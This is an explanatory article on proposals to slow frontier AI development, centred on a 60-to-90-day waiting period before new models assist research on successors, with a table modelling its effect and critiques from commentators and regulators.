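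Amodei's second essay proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. The first two are close to what the camps of 2025 had already agreed on, but the speed limit is new. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, Anthropic no longer lets a newly trained model that advances the state of the art help with non-safety research on future models for its first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

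The effect of a waiting period, unlike that of a capability threshold, depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose people would need a year to develop the next model without AI. Researchers use the old model while they wait and the new one afterwards. The table shows the total development time if AI speeds up research only slightly, and if it speeds up research by factors of 5 and 25, as in the AI 2027 team's takeoff forecast.

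| Speed-up from the old and new models | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 and 1.1 | 332 days | 332 days | 336 days |
| 5 and 25 | 15 days | 26 days | 73 days |

The longest wait would delay research by four days if the sceptics are right, and would slow it to a fifth of the speed it would otherwise reach if the AI 2027 team is right. The last figure is below 90 because the old model would finish the work before the wait ended. The two sides don't have to agree on a threshold or on whether AI has reached it, which avoids much of the problem with trip wires. But even with the wait, research would go five times as fast as people could manage without AI, so someone who fears a fast takeoff may want a stricter limit.

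The rule also depends on someone checking which models a company uses for research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The critics quoted by Freedom Bunker worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut down an AI project, and that large companies would write the rules to keep out competitors.

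OpenAI has suggested other ways to set the pace. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A few days earlier, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company had suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a limit based on it would help only if people agreed on how it relates to danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably distrust it for the same reason they distrust benchmark scores.

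Support for a slower pace has not yet made the industry slow down much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that the pace of development had doubled with Amodei's appeal for a slowdown. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released new versions of its own that autumn. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, but agreeing with competitors to slow down may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses this legal risk.

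The supporters agree on some proposals but disagree about what will happen if companies adopt them. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, and he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. thezvi supports audits, outside evaluators and strong liability rules, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause. All of them could support a 90-day wait, but when it ended, an agency would have to decide whether to extend it. A model that had passed every test so far might satisfy Amodei but not thezvi.
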